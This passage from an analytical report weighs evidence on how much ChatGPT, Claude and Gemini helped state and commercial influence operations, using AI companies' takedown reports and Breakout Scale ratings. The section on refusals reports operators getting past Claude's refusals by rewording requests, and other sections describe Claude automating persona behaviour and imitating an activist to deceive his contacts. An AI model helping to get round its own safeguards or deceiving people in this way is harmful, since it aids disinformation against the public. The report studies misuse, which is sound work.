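| Five campaigns (May 2024) | Several countries, including Israel | Text of many kinds, mixed with human work | No significant gain in audience from OpenAI's services | None above Two |
| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere | Articles, translations, comments | Single-digit reactions on Facebook, some articles in regional news outlets | Low Four |
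| No Bell (February 2026) | Russia | Long articles and posts about African politics | Few followers on Facebook, articles on African news sites | Low Four |
| Fish Food (February 2026) | Russia | Posts, translations, business proposals | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | High Three |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi (February 2026) | China | Polishing a status report, after a refusal to help plan | At most 108 views for a meme and four for a video | None given |
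| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | China | Comments, comic strips, code | No meaningful breakout | None given separately |
| Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | China | Comments, cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russia | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Russia | Internal reports, translations, some forgeries | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials | Five |
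| Bogus Bylines, articles (October 2026) | Iran | Editing articles, writing to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (October 2026) | Iran | Batches of comments | Few likes, views or replies | Two |

The highest ratings have clearly gone up. Four of the nine operations from 2026 reached Category Four or Five. (The subheading of Johnson's article calls the October ratings the first for high-impact campaigns, but Trolling Stone and No Bell had already reached Category Four in February.)

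Better models don't obviously explain the high ratings. ChatGPT improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, yet the Chinese operators in the June 2026 report got no further than the operators of 2024. The four campaigns with high ratings all got material into news outlets, but that is enough for a Four on this scale, so the link between news coverage and high ratings is partly a matter of definition. To find out whether AI helped, we have to look at how each campaign got its audience.

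### Seven tweets from one prompt

Fish Food, the operation linked to the Rybar network, comes close to a natural experiment because one prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on different X accounts. OpenAI gives figures for the most-viewed and least-viewed tweets.

| | Views | Account's followers | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed tweet | Over 150,000 | Over 600,000 | About 0.25 |
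| Least-viewed tweet | 57 | 827 | About 0.07 |
| Ratio | About 2,600 to 1 | About 725 to 1 | About 3.6 to 1 |

If views rose in proportion to followers, the tweet on the larger account would have had 57 × 725, or about 41,000 views. It had about 3.6 times as many. The difference in followers could therefore explain most of the gap, but not all of it. The successful tweet may have been better written, X may have recommended it to people who didn't follow the account, or the larger account may have had more active followers.

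Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, so if the operator kept the best tweet for the biggest account, some of the gap would come from the writing. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, and the numbers may have been different when the tweets were posted. Two accounts are also too few to show how views usually change with followers, and figures for the other four would help.

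The comparison also can't measure uplift, because all six tweets were AI-written and we don't know how tweets by Rybar's own writers would have done on the same accounts. The accounts sometimes posted text that did not come from OpenAI's models. If X could establish which of those posts people had written, it could come closer to measuring uplift by comparing them with AI-written posts on the same account.

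The figures are evidence against the idea that posting more can make up for a missing audience. An operator whose accounts were all like the smallest one would need about 2,600 tweets, at 57 views each, to get as many views as the successful tweet, and many of those views would come from the same few hundred people.

Fish Food also shows that writing can be a small part of an operation's budget. The main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a website for "investigative journalism" about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. At the midpoint of Musser's estimates, people could write 10,000 posts for about $3,650, or 0.6% of that sum, so even a model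 that wrote them for free would hardly have changed the project's cost. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so this part of the operation may never have gone beyond the proposal stage.

### Campaigns that hardly anyone saw

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi gives a rough idea of how much an operator loses when a model refuses to help. The user gave ChatGPT a six-part plan, and ChatGPT refused to help with it. The campaign's later status report covered every part except the praise for living conditions in Inner Mongolia. The refusal doesn't seem to have disrupted the planning much, although ChatGPT might have suggested something better than what the operators did alone.

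The campaign was ineffective. Its tweets and its posts on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, typically got no reactions. Its most popular meme there had 108 views. OpenAI did not give the campaign a Breakout rating.

The operators improved their Japanese. In October 2025 they launched a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont", and in November accounts posting the same memes began using a more idiomatic version. One YouTube channel posted the same video under both hashtags. Forecasters expected language models to help foreign operators with this kind of mistake. But the correction made no visible difference, whether or not AI helped with it, because almost nobody saw the posts.

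But view counts are a poor measure of some of the other work this user reported. One target was Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident on X. The user said that operators had filed thousands of reports against Hui's replies and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name brought up impostors instead. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports had caused the restriction. If they did, the Breakout Scale would not capture that success, because silencing someone doesn't require an audience.

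It's also hard to say what AI contributed to that harassment. The user claimed that one province alone had 300 operators, and described using locally run models for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork. The models plausibly made this work more efficient. But the operation had hundreds of staff who could do it by hand, and one of its campaigns, which spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, dates from August 2023.

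The two Chinese operations in the June 2026 report did use ChatGPT, and they fared no better. The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and generated comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which could save a lot of labour. They knew that distribution mattered, since one of their internal reports discussed reaching people through Facebook's groups, advertisements and recommendation system, but OpenAI found no meaningful breakout.

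The operators of Tech and Tariffs asked for short comments in bulk and for cartoons attacking American trade policy, specifying that the cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI put this activity in Category One, and most posts got little or no engagement.

The related X accounts that made false claims about a ChatGPT data leak did not appear to post text from OpenAI's models, but they failed as well. OpenAI found no authentic account with a large following that had repeated the claims. So within one network, posts failed to spread widely both with and without ChatGPT's help. This is only weak evidence that the writing made no difference, since the data-leak accounts may have used another model. A simpler explanation is that the accounts OpenAI checked were only months old and had few or no followers.

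The Russian operators behind the International Burke Institute worked harder to appear credible. They promoted a website describing the institute as a community of experts based in Israel, with Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its supposed members. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site also listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The site's "sovereignty index" portrayed Russia favourably.

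The operators mostly stole the institute's research instead of having a chatbot write it. OpenAI checked 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. Copying takes even less work than generating text, and a real paper is probably more convincing than an invented one. The alternative to using AI is often cheaper than hiring a staff of writers.

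The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts that promoted the site, and these typically got few views. Their Telegram channels did better, with around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote German posts for one of them, Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and may have helped keep its readers interested. But for a dozen channels, including that one, OpenAI describes operators using ChatGPT to make logos and summarize what the channels had published. Those uses were convenient for the operators but are unlikely to have brought in many followers.

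### Articles in real news outlets

Trolling Stone, a campaign defending the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, did badly on social media and somewhat better in the press. Its operators were in several countries. They mostly wrote prompts in Russian or English but produced articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish. One operator, in Pakistan, had links to an influence-for-hire business.

That operator's instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, so we can estimate how much labour a model could have saved. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a person writes 15 posts an hour, so 20 posts take 80 minutes. With a model that produces usable posts 75% of the time, the same 20 posts take about 18 minutes. In an eight-hour day, one worker could then supply about 27 accounts, compared with six by hand. Nobody has reported the real figures for this operation, but savings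 of about that size are plausible.

The operation saved labour but attracted very little attention. Most of its comments were replies to its own articles. Others appeared under music posts by Rolling Stone's Argentinian edition and complained about the magazine's coverage of Rudnev. Somebody replied "eh????" to one of these. OpenAI concluded that the activity seemed designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to achieve it.

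On 26 October 2025 a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT edit a rebuttal of Rolling Stone's story. The rebuttal appeared online the next day under what looked like a Spanish-speaking journalist's byline, and the operation's comments then linked to it. OpenAI could not establish how regional news outlets had come to publish some of the operation's other articles. ChatGPT may have helped to get them published if editors accepted them because they read well, but it probably didn't if the outlets were paid to run them or print almost anything.

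In No Bell, a similar campaign that targeted sub-Saharan Africa, a user who was probably in Russia used ChatGPT to write long articles and social media posts, sometimes pasting in a manager's detailed corrections in Russian. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to annoy President Trump's team. The campaign's Facebook pages attracted little interest. One had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none.

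But many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines used the same approach with more names. Its operators wrote about the conflict between the United States and Iran as seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized publications on international affairs. According to Antoniuk, the articles date from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of an influence-for-hire business, but could not identify the business.

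In this case the operators used ChatGPT on the material that reached the public. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that they used it to edit the articles and to pitch them to editors. Editors may turn down clumsy English, so better writing might have increased the reach of Bogus Bylines. It could not have done the same for the tweets about Takaichi, because an account with no followers stays unread however well its owner writes.

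The model most likely helped with the articles by providing fluent English and persuasive letters to editors. Volume can't have been its main contribution, because a hundred articles over 16 months is about six a month, or less than one for each invented journalist, and the total includes articles that one outlet republished from another. A single competent writer could have produced that many without AI. The model's help would have made little difference to an operator who already had a good translator, but for one who didn't, it may have determined whether editors published the articles at all.

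The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the commenting Category Two and the articles Category Four. As with Fish Food, one operator got very different results from one company's models. This comparison is looser than the Fish Food one because people read articles and comments differently, but it again suggests that the channel mattered more than access to AI.

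The Four may not mean a large audience. One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but most followers of a news outlet never see any particular article. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some may have had fewer readers than Fish Food's successful tweet.

To estimate how much AI helped, we would want to know how often editors rejected these writers before and after the operators had ChatGPT. OpenAI may have some of this information if operators pasted rejections into their conversations, and the outlets have the rest in their inboxes. Without it, the most reasonable guess is that AI gave Bogus Bylines and No Bell some additional reach, but we don't know how much.

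### Dark Clark

Dark Clark, the Russian operation with the Category Five rating, is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of its Latin American front organisation, the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk, the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region and India's relations with Latin American countries. The people behind the operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they were also interested in the domestic politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

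The Russian operators discussed the centre's wages with ChatGPT, as well as whom to hire and fire. OpenAI concluded from these conversations that the operators probably controlled the centre. Although they had a capable model, they paid unwitting local staff to write most of the centre's publications, the opposite of what was expected once text became easy to generate.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports on their work for a superior. This may have saved them time, and flattering reports may have helped them keep their funding, but the public never read the reports. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their account of their own success is unreliable.

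Some of their claims do hold up. They said that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Lima from a false address, posing as the regional education authority. The message told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. The Category Five rating is probably due in part to a reaction from someone so prominent.

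The email worked because it seemed to come from an authority that schools obey and touched on an old dispute between Poles and Ukrainians. Journalists then carried the story to a much larger audience than the operators could have reached with their own accounts. The volume and polish of the text mattered very little, since a forged letter can be a few sentences long and people forged letters well before there were chatbots.

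Other forgeries are better evidence that AI contributed. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write audio scripts, and that some of this material later spread online. Johnson describes two of the operation's recordings. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it.

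If ChatGPT wrote the script for the Bolivian recording, its text played a direct part in a false story that spread far enough for a government to respond. A model may have been useful because it could supply the local Spanish without anyone else learning of the deception. The Russians employed people who knew the region well, but those people believed they were doing legitimate research, so the Russians could not ask them to write a fake confession by a water company employee. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists translation and editing among the operators' uses of ChatGPT.

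But the operators could have found that help elsewhere, since a trusted translator or another company's model could also write a short script. The operators may also have had long experience. They asked ChatGPT about Politology, reportedly a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection. If the connection is real, much of the operation's skill at forging documents and setting up front organisations probably predates chatbots. OpenAI wrote that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

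The model probably sped up the paperwork and may have made some of the forgeries more convincing. We shouldn't assume it had no effect on the forgeries, since forged recordings were among the operation's most visible successes. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of the forgeries that shows which ones its models helped write and how far each one spread. If those made without ChatGPT's help spread just as far, that would be a good reason to think the operators hadn't needed it.

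## What Anthropic, Google and social media platforms report

OpenAI's ratings measure how far a campaign spread, but not how much work ChatGPT saved its operators. Anthropic tried to cover both in its September 2026 report, which describes nine influence operations as well as cases of hacking, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic rated the spread of most of the influence operations on the Breakout Scale, and says it tries to measure uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operator's work.

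### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic introduces this measure in its chapter on hacking, where it is easiest to apply. An example of speed is a member of an extortion group who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An example of scale is another hacker who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Anthropic doesn't define depth, but it seems to mean how far an attacker gets into a target's systems and how much specialist knowledge the model supplies.

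These figures cover what the hackers did with AI. Anthropic doesn't estimate what they would have done without it, beyond judging that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The closest comparison of before and after is in the chapter on surveillance. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used to have many teams of analysts, and now a single office produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. But Anthropic doesn't say how many investigations the old teams produced.

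Anthropic does not apply the measure in its chapter on influence operations. The cases include many numbers on scale, such as articles published and fake accounts created, but very little on speed. The clearest example of speed is from 11 September 2025, when the French agency's news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, but ordinary scheduling software could have done that. The files that some operators compiled on individual people might count as depth. Anthropic does not give matching figures for any of these operators before they had Claude.

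For influence operations, speed and scale measure only efficiency, because an article has no effect until somebody reads it. A faster or broader hacking campaign, by contrast, does more harm almost by definition, since every company that a hacker breaks into is a victim.

### A network in which Claude chose when to engage

Anthropic's first influence case, described in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), was an influence-for-hire business that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political views. The operator used Claude to write comments in the right language and to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

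According to Anthropic, the network's fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This figure doesn't measure the size of the audience, because Anthropic doesn't say how many real people replied, followed the fake accounts or noticed them. If a person had done the work by hand, spending a minute reading and reacting to one post from each of 30,000 real accounts, it would have taken 500 hours, or about three months for one employee. The real total could be several times higher if the personas kept returning to the same people, but a commercial firm could still have paid someone to do it.

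Even so, choosing posts to reply to is a form of distribution, because a comment under a popular post can be seen by that post's readers. Anthropic reports that none of the network's posts went viral, but adds that the operator was not aiming for that and preferred to promote moderate political views over a long period. The lack of a viral post is therefore weak evidence that the campaign failed. X and Facebook could assess its reach better by checking how many real users replied to the personas or followed them.

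This network came closer to the forecast of AI swarms than the campaigns OpenAI described did. Its personas were persistent, coordinated and active on two platforms, and a model made some of the tactical choices. Anthropic calls such systems semi-autonomous, but doesn't report how closely people supervised this one or whether the personas changed their approach when people responded badly. Operators were already handing some decisions to a model by early 2025, though the case doesn't show that this won them an audience.

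### Nine operations from 2026

The operations in the 2026 report range from one person with a script to the staff of state broadcasters.

| Operator | What Claude helped produce | Evidence of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little observable engagement | Two |
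| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site, false dossiers | Only the company's own figures | Two |
| Iranian exile group | Private conversations, profiles of individuals, videos | The group's own television, radio and social media | Two |
| One user in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories | Matching videos, but no wider audience found | Three |
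| Three Iranian state bodies | Plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| One user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for the United Nations, reports, files on politicians | Activity on several platforms, wider attention unconfirmed | Three |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
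| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | About 2,000 views for one post, at least one broadcast | None given |

Anthropic concludes from these cases that most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that it had the widest real reach where state media distributed it. The ratings mostly fit this conclusion. None of the four operations in the first two categories had a state broadcaster behind it, and the only operation rated Category Four had a radio station.

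#### The two commercial networks

The French agency, LKM Company, built a large network of fake news sites and X accounts that had very few readers. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 further accounts commented on the articles. The agency used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others from real reporting, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The network's articles included 318 about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mostly supported its government. Fake personas also followed the network's X accounts, so having followers was not evidence of real interest. In the network's first weeks, most of these personas had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

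But likes and comments may be a poor measure of this network's readership, because the agency designed its articles to raise the sites' position in search results, and outsiders can't see visits from search engines. Counting those visits would take the sites' own traffic records or data from a search company. Chatbots could become another route to readers that outsiders can't see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, in the autumn of 2026. There is no evidence that either route worked for the French agency, but "little observable engagement" is a weaker finding for a website than for a social media post.

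The figures in the Malaysian case are the largest but also the least reliable. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform advertised as "military-grade". The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to plan messages for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboards showed millions of unverified likes and views. Even if accurate, these counts would be weak evidence about Malaysian voters, because the company's own fake accounts produced the reactions. The parts that an outsider can check look much smaller. The operation's news site, Malaysia Pulse, dates from May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had a single video. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

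Claude's main contribution to this operation was programming. Musser's estimate of savings covered only the writing of posts, so it would leave out any savings on engineers the company might otherwise have had to hire. Those savings could be larger than the savings on text, and they could help new firms enter the business, as forecasters expected. A firm can sell such a platform to a client who never learns how few real people it reaches.

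#### Operations with a broadcaster

By contrast, the Russian operator in the Central African Republic could already reach an audience through Radio Lengo Songo, and also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime. The operator supplied talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that sounded like the work of a local journalist. Reused templates suggest that most of the planning took place before anyone used Claude.

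The four accounts linked to Russian state media worked in a similar way. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American audience. An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions and scripts for live television, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these aired. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output involved Claude.

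The three Iranian bodies paid for some of their reach. One of them, a propaganda office in Mashhad, ran a "content factory" that repackaged the security services' public reporting under invented personas. The office paid to promote this material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Many Iranians may have seen it, but the payments and the channels' existing subscribers would explain that without any contribution from Claude.

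Anthropic's conclusion that state media outlets have wide reach is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The company gives no listener figures for Radio Lengo Songo, and its only audience figure for the Russian outlets is about 2,000 views for one Telegram post. It infers wide reach from the size of the channels, which is reasonable because a daily FM programme will have more listeners than a new fake account has readers. But this is the potential audience, and almost none of it counts as uplift from Claude, because the outlets already had listeners before their staff started using it.

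#### What refusals changed

Claude refused some of these operators' requests, but this usually had little effect on the operation as a whole. The operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that a scoring system for the station's staff rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. The builders of the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording after a refusal and carried on.

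The first of these refusals may have mattered a great deal to the people who would have been named. But refusals seem to have delayed the operators by only the few minutes they needed to reword their requests. This is a reason to be careful with tests that count how often a model refuses a single request, because a real operator can break up a task, describe it differently, or do the worst part without the model.

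### Private audiences

Two of the nine operations targeted people who barely register on the Breakout Scale. In one, the Iranian exile group, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, learn to write like him, and talk politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The group also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and once sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

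This case comes closest to the experiments in which chatbots changed opinions by replying to what people said. The contacts had an additional reason to listen because they thought they were talking to somebody they knew. AI may also have done something here that would have been hard to do by hand, since imitating one person's style in dozens of conversations requires a good memory and a lot of patience. Nobody outside the group knows whether the contacts changed their minds or did anything as a result.

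The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates sought an even narrower audience. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its overview of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of this case says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats heard the testimony without knowing its true origin, that would be a notable success even without any engagement on social media. However, that success would depend more on obtaining the speaking slots than on using a model to draft the text.

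### One person and the work of a team

Anthropic makes its strongest claims about efficiency, not reach. It says that Claude let individual employees of Russian state media produce what would normally take a whole editorial team, and that the Iranian bodies used it to write plans that would otherwise have needed "a fully staffed program office". These would be large savings in labor, but the evidence for them is mostly the volume and variety of the text in Anthropic's records and the company's estimate of how many people it would take to write it.

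The Bangladeshi case has the best evidence. One person wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts on each run. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is the output of 100 runs. Another script queued the finished videos on YouTube far in advance. Writing that many stories and headlines in Bengali would have taken one person weeks, so Claude almost certainly saved time on the writing. We still don't know how long the videos took to make.

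How much work Claude saved the French agency depends on how the agency would have produced the 8,913 articles without it, which Anthropic doesn't say. If a person needed an hour to write each article, the total would be about five years of full-time work. But many of the articles were rewrites of existing stories, and an employee willing to ignore copyright might have produced each one in ten minutes with a translation program. At that rate, the total would be about ten months. Both rates are illustrative, but the totals differ by a factor of six, and either could be described as the work of a team.

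An operation that uses a single Claude account can still involve many people. The office in Mashhad used dozens of activists. The exile group had a committee to approve content and editors to correct it. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score the radio station's journalists and recommend which ones to dismiss, which implies that Claude had not replaced them. Anthropic says that in several cases Claude was added to a pipeline that people were already running. This suggests that Claude made existing teams more productive, which is a more modest claim than that it let one person do the work of a team.

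Using Claude to write some of the documents may not have saved any work. One of the Iranian bodies used it to produce a nine-part plan for influence abroad and an organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Without Claude, staff might have written the same plans, or officials might have made do with something shorter. In the second case, Claude made the plans longer without freeing anyone for other work.

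Anthropic could test its claims better than anyone else, because a ban abruptly cuts off an operator's access to Claude. Investigators could count the articles that the former Sputnik editor published in the months before opening an account, while using it, and after losing it. A sharp fall after the ban would be good evidence that the editor had relied on Claude to produce much of the output. Steady output would be harder to interpret, since the editor might have switched to another model. Radio Lengo Songo would allow a longer comparison, because it broadcast for years before its staff could use Claude.

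### Google's unchanged verdict

Google has reported on the misuse of Gemini, its language model, since January 2025, and has reached the same conclusion about influence operations nearly every time. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) drew on the company's research during 2024, according to TechTarget. Google judged that AI let operators "move faster and at higher volume" without enabling disruptive change, as Iran International quotes it. *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, notes that Iran accounted for three-quarters of influence operators' use of Gemini. This doesn't mean that Iranian campaigns were the most effective or that Iran was the heaviest user of AI in general.

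By November 2025, operators were asking Gemini to help build tools to automate parts of their work. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the company found no evidence that the automation succeeded and did not find the articles Gemini helped write anywhere online. It also reports that none of the attempts created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns.

In the same report, Google announced a new phase in hackers' use of AI because it had found malware that queried a language model while running. This makes its assessment of influence operations more credible, since Google would probably not have drawn attention to the malware if it wanted to play down the misuse of AI, and it could have made a similar claim about propaganda if it wanted to exaggerate that misuse.

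Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) repeated this assessment in February, adding that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. In the May edition, Google again saw no breakthrough and still had not found the Gemini-assisted content in circulation. But it thought operators were getting better at building tools, and it dropped its earlier statement that it had seen no successful automation. It also noticed more AI-generated narration, including suspected voice cloning by the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload. The May report's summary makes a stronger claim, that AI helps operators fabricate "digital consensus" at scale, but the section on influence operations contains no measure of scale and no audience figures.

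In September 2026, Google still held that AI had improved translation, content creation and persona building without producing a major leap, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). Google also said that it had not seen interactive AI bots deployed successfully in a live influence campaign. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, as saying that all threat actors probably use AI by now and have benefited from it. If nearly every operator has the same tools, AI can make all of them more efficient without giving any of them an advantage in the competition for readers. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) highlighted a shift towards autonomous attacks in hacking.

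Google doesn't define "breakthrough", and an operator who published ten times as many articles with the same staff could still count as more productive rather than as a breakthrough. Google's verdict is therefore compatible with Anthropic's claims about one person doing the work of many. It rules out more dramatic advances, such as a campaign that could do things no human staff could do.

It is also unclear why Google did not find Gemini's text in circulation. The operators may never have published it or may have edited it until it no longer matched, or Google may have missed it. Google is in a better position to look than most, since it runs YouTube and a search engine, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both found exact copies of text that their models wrote. That makes it more likely that much of the material went unpublished or reached very few people. But this kind of search would miss printed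 posters and private messages.

### Where the companies agree and differ

Social media companies can see parts of an operation that AI developers miss. In August 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, judged that generative AI had brought the operators it removed only incremental gains in productivity and content, and had not made their networks harder to disrupt. Meta looks for accounts that behave in a coordinated way, and better writing doesn't hide that coordination. Microsoft's threat analysts wrote the same month that nearly all the state-backed operators they followed had tried to use AI content, but that many had returned to simpler methods, such as basic edits and putting a trusted logo on a false story. Both statements are more than two years old and predate every operation in Anthropic's 2026 report, so they don't show whether newer models have helped operators more.

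Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all found that AI made operators more productive, and neither they nor Microsoft credited it with winning a large new audience. Their agreement is some evidence, because developers that read prompts and platforms that watch accounts make different mistakes. But it is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be. Anthropic and OpenAI exchange tips and use the same rating scale. Google's updates from November 2025 to May 2026 each cover influence operations in a few paragraphs, without ratings. None of the five companies has published a count of what the same operator produced with and without AI.

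Google's and Anthropic's reports differ most clearly on automation. In April 2025 Anthropic described a network that let Claude choose its accounts' actions, but through February 2026 Google saw no evidence that operators had automated their campaigns successfully. In September 2026 Google had still seen no interactive bots succeed in a live campaign. That same month, Anthropic described the exile group's conversations with the activist's contacts.

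The word "successfully" may explain part of the difference. The Bangladeshi program ran with very little supervision but found no audience that Anthropic could detect, so one company might call it automated and another a failure. The companies also have different customers. The builders of the Malaysian platform used Claude Code, a version of Claude made for programming, and operators who want to automate their work may prefer it to Gemini. For forecasting misuse, one working example on Claude matters more than the lack of examples on Gemini, because operators can choose which model to use.

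Some operators probably use several models at once, which limits what any single company can say about uplift. Anthropic traced the radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, and OpenAI saw signs that Dark Clark was also connected to Politology. The operator of the radio campaign used Claude to write scripts that went on air, while the people behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT mostly for reports to a superior. If both connections are real, each company saw only part of Politology's use of AI, and neither could have worked out from its own records how much AI helped the organisation overall.

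## Campaigns measured before and after they adopted AI

Outside researchers have come closer than the AI companies to measuring uplift, by following campaigns from before their operators used AI until some time afterwards. These comparisons include a record of what the operators did without AI, whereas readers of a takedown report have to guess what they would have managed. OpenAI found that operators mostly add AI to the way they already work, which makes the comparison easier because the operation stays much the same.

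The comparison can still mislead. If Y is the number of articles an operation publishes each day, then

Y(after) − Y(before) = uplift + effect of everything else that changed

An operator who gets a bigger budget might buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month, and a before-and-after comparison would then count the new staff's output as an effect of AI. One remedy is to also track a similar operation that did not adopt AI. If the adopter goes from 50 to 150 articles a day while the other operation goes from 50 to 80 over the same weeks, the estimated uplift from AI is 70 articles a day rather than 100.

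Operators also choose when to adopt AI, and they may do so when they are planning to expand. Interruptions they don't choose would be better evidence. Peter Benzoni, a researcher at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, describes how a regional internet outage exposed one operation, and urges others to look for gaps in a campaign's output that coincide with outages or software releases. Researchers could use outages at AI companies in the same way. If a fake news site stopped publishing whenever a model was offline, its operators would clearly depend on the model from day to day, although they might find a substitute if they lost it permanently.

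### DC Weekly

A Russian operation ran *DC Weekly*, a website with invented journalists that looked like a Washington news site. It planted more than a dozen false stories there, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, and surrounded them with a steady supply of political news from other outlets. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren compare the site before and after its operators began using a language model. The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles published from April to November of that year.

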